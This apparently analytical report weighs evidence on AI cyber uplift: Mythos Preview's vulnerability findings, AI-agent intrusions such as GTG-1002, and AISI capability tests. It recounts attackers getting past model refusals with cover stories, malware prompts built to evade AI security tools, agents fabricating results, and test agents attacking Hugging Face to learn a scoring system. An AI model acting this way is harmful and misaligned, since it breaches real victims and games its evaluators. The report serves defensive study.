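Anthropic based its early claim of "thousands" of severe flaws on a sample. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this agreement held for the remaining reports, they would have more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

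Mythos Preview's severity ratings held up less well in a larger sample. By 22 May, outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 1,587 of these (90.6%) were real flaws and 1,094 (62.4%) were confirmed as high or critical. That is still a large number of dangerous flaws, but more than a third of the model's high or critical ratings were not confirmed.

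Maintainers were stricter still. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the published findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated for severity. Claude had put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while maintainers had put only 51.3% there. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and has followed Project Glasswing critically since its launch. His sample may not represent findings that were unpublished or that maintainers had not rated. Even so, Claude's unreviewed severity ratings are a poor basis for counting dangerous flaws.

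### Where the reports went

The public record of Anthropic's open-source work comes mainly from Anthropic's own dashboard and from outsiders' records of it at different dates. On 23 May, for example, Coopersmith (2026) copied the previous day's totals to an open-source security mailing list in a message titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Anthropic's count | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
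|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The number of candidate flaws falls most before any maintainer sees a report. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 valid. Most of the other 31,000 or so were still awaiting human review, which Anthropic describes as the slowest part of the process. Anthropic had also not yet reported some confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity.

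Anthropic relaxed its checks as the backlog grew. In April it said that professional reviewers would validate every report before a maintainer received it, and that it would announce any change. By November it had sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without the same independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. Anthropic now warns on the dashboard that these reports may include false positives.

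The second source is VulnCheck's tracking of CVE records, the industry's public identifiers for vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 of them to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published that year. It found evidence that attackers had exploited two of these flaws.

VulnCheck also reported that Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings marked only 217 as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated that number in the trade press. Anthropic's own dashboard gave a total of 629, and the company's glossary doesn't explain the gap. The lower number is probably an undercount, since VulnCheck had traced more than twice that many CVE records to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish such records together with a fix. On either count, maintainers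 had fixed only a small share of what the models had found.

The ledger marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of the company's own findings. VulnCheck wrongly took them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. The repeats do suggest that the candidate total counts some flaws twice.

Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. In an earlier check, VulnCheck noted that AISLE, a company that also uses AI to search for flaws, had found a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

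VulnCheck also doubted Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2%, the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Anthropic counts a real bug as a true positive even if someone had already reported it or maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach the affected code.

### What the maintainers said

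The fullest account from a maintainer comes from Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices. In May 2026, he received a report on curl, produced with Mythos Preview, that listed five supposed vulnerabilities. According to Garrity's summary, three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. Stenberg rated the real vulnerability low severity.

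This was a small test. Stenberg saw only a report and did not run the model himself, as Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* pointed out. It was also a hard test, because other AI tools had already checked the code. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg wrote that tools including AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He doubted that Mythos Preview was much better than those tools, but he expected any project that had not yet scanned its code with AI to find a great many flaws by doing so.

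The May report did not settle how secure curl was or show that it had almost no flaws left. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would bring forward its October release after receiving a report of a "rather significant flaw". The release would fix that flaw and 21 less serious ones. Some of the 22 may have been in newer code.

A larger batch followed in the autumn, after Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends its findings to open-source projects that sign up for it. Stenberg (2026) gives the project's verdicts on 45 findings from Anthropic:

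| Verdict by curl | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

In the last case, the recommended change would have introduced the very vulnerability that the report warned about.

These results help to explain why Anthropic and its critics disagree so sharply. The model was right in 41 of the 45 cases (91%) if any real bug counts as a true positive, which is close to the rate on Anthropic's dashboard, but in only 11% if the bug has to be a vulnerability. Stenberg noted that the 11% rate was below the average for vulnerability reports to curl in 2026, and that an unusually high share of the findings were ordinary bugs. An ordinary bug may still be worth fixing, but volunteers have to treat it as urgent when it is reported as a vulnerability.

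Maintainers were already short of time. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), the curl project announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that several maintainers were severely overstretched and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. It said severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch.

Mozilla had much better results than curl. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla has paid staff who know the code and could work with the model directly, while curl received a list of findings from someone else. The difference in results may therefore be due as much to who read the output as to the code.

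There is less evidence for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anthropic's dashboard lists two published kernel CVEs, both rated high severity. Either flaw could give an ordinary user of a machine full control over it. The kernel's developers issue their own CVE records, generally for bugs they have already fixed, so the records are good evidence that these flaws were real. The records don't show how many other reports the developers received or rejected.

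### Could other models have found the same flaws?

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap beyond earlier models. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier said it was "just not true" that the model was better than others at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details.

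Other companies' tools had already found real flaws in curl and OpenSSL, which gives him some support. Anthropic also concedes that many publicly available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities. Its business customers used its ordinary Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after it released a scanning tool to them.

But evidence that other tools find flaws does not show that they can reproduce what Mythos Preview found. To test this fairly, a tester would have to give a smaller or openly available model the same whole program, from before the fix, with the same budget and no hint about where to look. Giving it only the few lines that contain the flaw would skip most of the search. The tester would also have to count false alarms, since a model that calls every function dangerous will flag all the flawed ones too.

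Anthropic's own comparisons suggest that Mythos Preview's gain over earlier models was smaller in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest steps, while Mythos Preview produced 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, which neither of the other two did.

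The difference was far greater in the Firefox exploit test. Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6, and partly succeeded in another 29 attempts. These exploits worked in a stand-alone version of Firefox's JavaScript engine. An attacker would also have to escape the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer.

Schneier and Anthropic could therefore both be largely right. Cheaper models may find many of the same flaws, while Mythos Preview is much better at turning them into attacks. XBOW tested the model on its own benchmark of web exploits and, in a statement Anthropic quoted, called it a significant step up over all existing models. The UK's AISI found Mythos Preview to be the strongest model it had tested on simulated networks. Neither test repeated Anthropic's search for zero-days.

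### Confirmed, and taken on trust

Outsiders have confirmed that AI systems find unknown flaws in important software, and that some are severe. SQLite's developers fixed the first flaw Big Sleep found, DARPA's organisers scored its finalists against flaws the organisers had planted, and Mozilla rated 14 of the flaws Opus 4.6 found as high severity. Even VulnCheck, the most persistent critic of Project Glasswing, accepts that AI is effective at finding vulnerabilities and has traced hundreds of published ones to Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research institute, found a spike in severe published vulnerabilities in 2026 in data from 21 large software organisations. It thinks easier discovery is almost certainly part of the cause, but it can't rule out other causes.

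Anthropic is still the only source for the largest totals. In May the company said that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws in their own software. By October it was claiming at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all severities, found between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That number comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The partners may well be right about their own code, but outsiders cannot see most of it, and companies do not usually publish a record for every flaw they fix.

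The claim about exploits matters most for uplift because an attacker needs only one flaw that works. Anthropic says engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. If that is typical, the model gives novices a kind of help that no company had reported before 2025. The published flaws show that the model can find weaknesses, but they don't show what a novice could do with it against a defended network.

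## What do the reports of AI-run intrusions show?

In most misuse that companies reported before mid-2025, a person asked a model for help and then carried out the attack. From August 2025, Anthropic and Google described attackers who let an AI agent run commands inside victims' networks. These cases matter for judging uplift because they involve real targets, which most tests lack. But nearly everything known about them comes from the companies that reported them.

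### Extortion through a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a case, labelled GTG-2002, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that included a cover story about authorised security testing.

The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords inside the networks it entered, and disguised attack tools to evade antivirus software. It then sorted the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

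According to Anthropic, the operation "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Anthropic did not say how many of them lost data or whether any paid.

Anthropic also changed how it described the agent's independence. In August, Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as OODA Loop quotes him. In November, when Anthropic reported a more autonomous case, it said that people had been "very much in the loop" in the summer. The two descriptions can both be true if the agent worked on every stage while a person directed it, but readers who saw only the first might have thought that the person had little to do.

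Anthropic concluded that one criminal with an agent could have the impact of a whole team. That is plausible, given how much reading and writing the agent did, but Anthropic did not estimate how many organisations a lone extortionist could handle before AI agents were available.

### Malware that calls a model

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that queries a language model while running and acts on the reply, whereas ordinary malware carries its instructions with it. Google listed five malware families with new AI features. It had seen three of them in real operations and classed the other two as experimental, including the proof-of-concept ransomware PromptLock.

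The three differed in how far they used AI. FRUITSHELL contains prompts meant to get it past security tools that use language models, so it tries to evade AI rather than get help from it. QUIETVAULT steals software developers' credentials and uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for more. PROMPTSTEAL is the clearest case of malware calling a model in an attack. APT28, the Russian group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, used it against Ukraine. The program was disguised as an image generator and queried an openly available model for Windows commands to collect system information and copy documents.

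A competent programmer could have written those commands into the malware in a few minutes. Fetching them from a model may make the malware harder to recognise, but it makes the malware dependent on an outside service. PROMPTSTEAL also ran the commands it received without checking them. The method was new, but it probably gave APT28 little uplift.

The other experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, was even less developed. Its author wanted Gemini to keep rewriting the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, but had disabled the self-update function. Google said the program could not yet compromise a device or network.

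In November 2025, Google declared that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains. Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again described such gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development during the last quarter of 2025. Both statements can be true, but the change in attackers' behaviour was smaller than the November declaration suggested.

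Using AI could also expose attackers. An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used the information to disrupt the group's campaign.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

On 13 November 2025, eight days after Google's report, Anthropic announced what it believed was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) as both a full report and a shorter post.

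Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent while banning accounts and notifying victims. The attackers, whom it named GTG-1002, had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

The attackers built a program that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude Code. The copies could use ordinary security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers told Claude they worked for a security company carrying out defensive tests.

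Once an operator named a target, the agent surveyed the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities, and wrote and tested exploits. Inside a network, it collected passwords, found out which systems they opened, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It kept detailed notes, so an operator could resume an intrusion days later or hand it to another team.

Anthropic gave two examples of how the agent and its operators divided the work:

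| Task | Agent's time | Operator's time | Operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a vulnerability | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved the exploitation |
| Extracting data from a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved what to take |

In the shorter post, Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each intrusion campaign. They chose the target, decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further into the network, and decided which data to take. This human involvement is consistent with the NCSC's May 2025 forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027.

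The agent also made things up. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Someone had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A day after publishing the post, Anthropic corrected its claim that the agent had made "thousands of requests per second" at its peak. The corrected version says the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second. The error was large and affected the main claim, because Anthropic had cited the pace of the operation as proof that the AI was acting autonomously. Several requests per second is still too fast for a person typing, but ordinary scanning software easily exceeds it. The pace shows that software was sending the requests, but not how much the model was deciding for itself.

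Anthropic had "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group but published no evidence for this. Independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution at the time, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the attribution "unfounded speculation".

### Eighty to ninety percent of what?

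The best-known claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. In the full report, Anthropic applied that figure to "all tactical work" and estimated that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. It based these estimates on the number and pace of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation. In the shorter post, Anthropic applied the 80 to 90% figure to "the campaign", which could also include choosing the targets and building the program that ran the agents.

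In the two examples above, the agent's share would be between 86% and 99% if measured by time, but much lower if measured by critical decisions.

Neither share measures uplift. Software was already doing most of the actions in many attacks before language models existed, since a conventional scanner can send thousands of requests after a person types one command. To measure uplift, Anthropic would need to know how the same group would have done against similar targets with its usual tools. It would also need to count all the group's staff time, including time spent building the program and checking the agent's false results.

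An agent that does 85% of the tactical work could give attackers no uplift or a fourfold gain in break-ins per hour of work. Suppose a team spends 1,000 hours attacking 30 organisations with its usual tools and gets into six, which is about 167 hours per break-in. It then attacks 30 similar organisations with the agent, spending 250 hours building the program, 150 supervising the agent and 100 checking its results. Each break-in still takes about 167 hours if the team gets into three organisations, but about 83 if it gets into six. If the next campaign reuses the program and also gets into six, each break-in would take about 42 hours.

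Klein told VentureBeat that Claude was doing the work of "nearly an entire red team", a group of specialists who break into systems to test them. VentureBeat also cited a figure of 10 to 15 skilled operators for a traditional campaign. That figure could begin to serve as a baseline for comparison, but neither it nor any basis for it appears in Anthropic's full report.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

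Security specialists objected most to the lack of technical evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, according to CyberScoop. These are traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts Anthropic's report with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners, which did include such indicators. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the Anthropic report "90% Flex 10% Value".

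Anthropic said it had shared information with the authorities and affected organisations. That may have helped the victims it knew about, but the critics were right that it did not help anyone else look for the attackers or check Anthropic's account. The missing indicators are a reason to be less confident in that account, though they aren't evidence that the campaign was invented.

Beaumont also said that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic had conceded much of this in its report, which said that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, but it argued that their achievement was to have an agent coordinate those tools. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later supported this argument in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* by comparing GTG-1002 with other accounts that Anthropic had banned. GTG-1002 used 30 attack techniques.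 Dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk used about as many, but GTG-1002 stood out because its agent linked its techniques into whole intrusions.

This answers the complaint about common tools well. Beaumont's objection, like the 2024 searches for new techniques, does not settle whether attackers were working faster. A state group that could already break into these organisations might gain no new capability from an agent but still save a lot of labour. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) similarly noted that state hackers had long had the advantage without AI.

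Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much cooperation from a model that often refuses other people's requests. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes his remarks to Ars Technica. However, Google had described a similar case in which an attacker linked to China asked Gemini to identify vulnerabilities on a compromised system. Gemini refused, but gave useful help after the attacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest. Cover stories can work, although one successful prompt is easier to explain than a campaign that lasted for days.

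The small number of successes is harder to interpret. A handful out of 30 is a low rate for a campaign that Anthropic called highly sophisticated. But the group's usual success rate isn't public, and an espionage agency might accept many failures if each attempt requires few resources. Guru and colleagues later wrote that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, again without naming any.

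Some critics thought the report was advertising, including the security researcher Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic does sell AI to defenders, and it ended the report by urging security teams to use AI. But it also disclosed that spies had used its product against governments and that the product had fabricated results, which a company would be unlikely to invent for an advertisement. Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason to distrust its emphasis on "80 to 90%" than to doubt that the campaign happened.

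Others accepted the account and thought the campaign marked a turning point. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it the dawn of a new era for AI agents in cyberattacks, while noting that people had monitored the agents' work. The evidence for that conclusion was fairly good on the agents' autonomy but weak on their effectiveness.

### Zero-days built with AI

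In May 2026 Google reported a zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI, the first such case it knew of. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. It bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password.

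Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped the attackers find and exploit the flaw. It inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google did not have the attackers' conversations with a model and did not think they had used Gemini.

The style of the code is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google also cited the type of flaw, a mistaken exception that the developer had written into the login rules. Conventional testing tools tend to miss logic errors like this, and language models are better at spotting them. This makes it more likely that AI found the flaw, but doesn't prove it.

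Google thought its discovery of the exploit might have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) added that the criminals' mistakes had probably interfered with their use of the exploit. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw, and reported no victims. IANS Research's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026) interpreted the case as a faster version of existing work rather than a new kind of attack. But a zero-day would have been valuable to the criminals even if they found it by conventional means.

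Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a French-speaking activist who used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The exploit created an administrator account without a password and worked on at least four victims' websites. Anthropic could see the activist develop and debug the exploit with Claude, so it didn't have to infer the use of AI from the style of the code. Anthropic did not say whether Claude or the activist had found the flaw.

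Microsoft has also said that attackers use AI to research exploits, write phishing messages, create false identities and summarise stolen data. These uses are mostly forms of assistance, and they are closer to those Microsoft described in 2024 than to GTG-1002.

### Five operations from 2026

Anthropic's September report covers activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases involved agents in attacks on real organisations:

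| Case | Attackers | What the agents did | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies, consistent with public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware after security software detected it, organised stolen email | More than 20 organisations targeted; email stolen from at least 8 |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Searched for exposed credentials and extracted data | Data from about 200 customers of one breached software company |
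| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock | About 50 organisations targeted; several breached |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | Tested websites for flaws and exploited them | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | Researched targets, reviewed code, helped to build tools | At least 14 of 42 targets breached |

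These cases answer some of the objections to the GTG-1002 report. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the groups, so defenders can look for them. For the Russian case, a separate report that Microsoft had published in July 2026 corroborates the method used to steal data and deliver malware through hotel Wi-Fi, but it doesn't establish how much of the work AI did.

The reported damage was also more specific. The Russian group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers used a single stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The activist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and built a search engine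 that let anyone look up supporters of the movement by name.

Anthropic now defines uplift as how much more harm attackers cause with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. This is the right comparison, but the report describes only attacks that used AI. Three hours is fast for taking over a company's cloud systems, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the same criminals would typically take without an agent. Its claim that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an expert judgment, and it published no estimate to support it. The claim is most convincing for the activist, because one person breached at least 14 organisations, built a search platform and processed tens of millions of records.

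The evidence that AI has removed the need for skill is weaker. Anthropic says sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and CyberScoop led its coverage with that claim. But the two undergraduates in the Chinese-speaking group were studying computer engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The activist built a custom scanner and ran several agents together. These cases are better evidence that AI lets a few capable people do the work of a larger team than that it lets a novice do so.

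In these operations, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic wrote that "autonomy and harm are separate axes" and that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. None of the operations depended on a wholly new technique. The attackers mostly got in through stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched systems, but agents let them try more targets with fewer people.

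Such operations were not typical of misuse either. Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report. Few of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used AI to move through a network after breaking in. In the year to March 2026, the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection might explain part of the rise. Anthropic also assigned the ratings itself, and based them on how concerning an account's behaviour was rather than whether an attack worked.

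### When the attacker is a test

In 2026, developers' own agents also broke into real systems during tests. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring system worked. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These incidents are stronger evidence of autonomy than GTG-1002, because no operator had chosen the victims or approved the break-ins. But they don't measure uplift, because there was no human attacker whose results could be compared with and without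 AI. The agents also ran on a developer's computing power, and one of Anthropic's three models was for internal use only, so a criminal could not simply have repeated the attacks.

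## How did controlled tests change developers' risk ratings?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking one of the tests that developers use to judge how dangerous a model is. Scores on these tests rose steeply from 2024 to 2026, and developers' risk ratings rose with them. OpenAI rated its models "low" for cyber risk in 2024 and put GPT-6 Astra at "critical", its highest level, in September 2026. But no fixed score moves a model up a level, and OpenAI also changed what its levels mean.

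### How testers measure hacking ability

Capture-the-flag tasks are the easiest to mark, because the model either submits the hidden string or doesn't. AISI groups its tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes 70 tasks: 18 for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. The tasks include attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out what a program does without its source code.

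A success rate depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks, so AISI also estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, which may differ from the time the model takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. Based on its results across all the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 16 minutes.

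A cyber range tests whether a model can combine such skills in one attack. The model starts with access to one part of the network, and AISI counts how many steps of the attack it completes.

All these results depend on how much computing the tester allows, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that bigger token budgets raised scores on cyber tasks, and that newer models generally got further when the budget was large. A small fixed budget can therefore understate the progress from one model to the next.

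The software around a model also affects its score. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one model, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) adds that the improved version needed only about 13% as many tokens as the original to reach a 25% success rate.

### From school exercises to expert tasks

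AISI published its first test results in May 2024, covering five models that it did not name. Several could solve security exercises written for school pupils but struggled with those for university students.

By December 2025, AISI was reporting that the best models completed apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time, compared with less than 9% in late 2023. In 2025, a model also solved expert-level tasks for the first time. Models still did poorly when they had to link several steps. On one cyber range, they were getting better at capturing the easiest of the first three flags but rarely captured the other two.

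AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic's new model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025. The rise is too large to be luck, but the exact percentage is based on few tasks, since only eight of the 70 in AISI's set are at this level. AISI's description of the apprentice level also changed, from less than a year's experience in the December report to one to three years in the July 2026 post. The level names are therefore only a rough guide to whom a model could replace.

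### How fast did the time horizon grow?

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. The last column shows Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon after a year of that growth.

| AISI's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | 16 minutes becomes |
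|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes |

A difference of a few months in doubling time has a large effect over a year. Ministers told businesses that AI capabilities were doubling every 4 months, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. That rate would mean eightfold growth in a year.

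Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the different starting dates. The trend in AISI's December report went back to early 2023. The February estimate began in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Leaving out the slower early period would shorten the doubling time even if progress had been steady since 2024.

The February estimate does not depend on any one model. When AISI removed models one at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate software engineering tests.

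Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both the 8-month and the 4.7-month trends. The margin is hard to measure because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and none that would take more than 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the limit, and the sixth every time without it. With no limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump.

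### A 32-step attack

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network.

Models had made slow progress on the multi-step attack scenario before 2026. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) reported that, with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never completed the attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

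In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment also included newer results for American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Reported | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
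| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The two institutes did not name the leading American models in their text. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* (2026), describing an AISI chart, identifies GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 as the two that come close to completing the attack on average.

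With ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be chance. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site, provides better evidence that the later version of Mythos Preview had improved. The earlier version could not complete it, and the later one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

An attacker can also improve on a 30% success rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt is independent and a failure does not alert anyone, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts need not be expensive. AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, although that model never finished.

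Sources differ on how long the same attack would take a person. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, and the paper by Folkerts and colleagues both put AISI's estimate at 14 hours. AISI gave 20 hours in its post on Mythos Preview and in both of its July publications. The range had 32 steps throughout, so AISI appears to have raised its estimate, and 20 hours is the current one.

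The steps also differ in length. The best run that Folkerts and colleagues reported completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but they estimated that those steps would take a person only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for all 32. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps in April therefore probably overstates how much of the human work it did.

### No one defending the network

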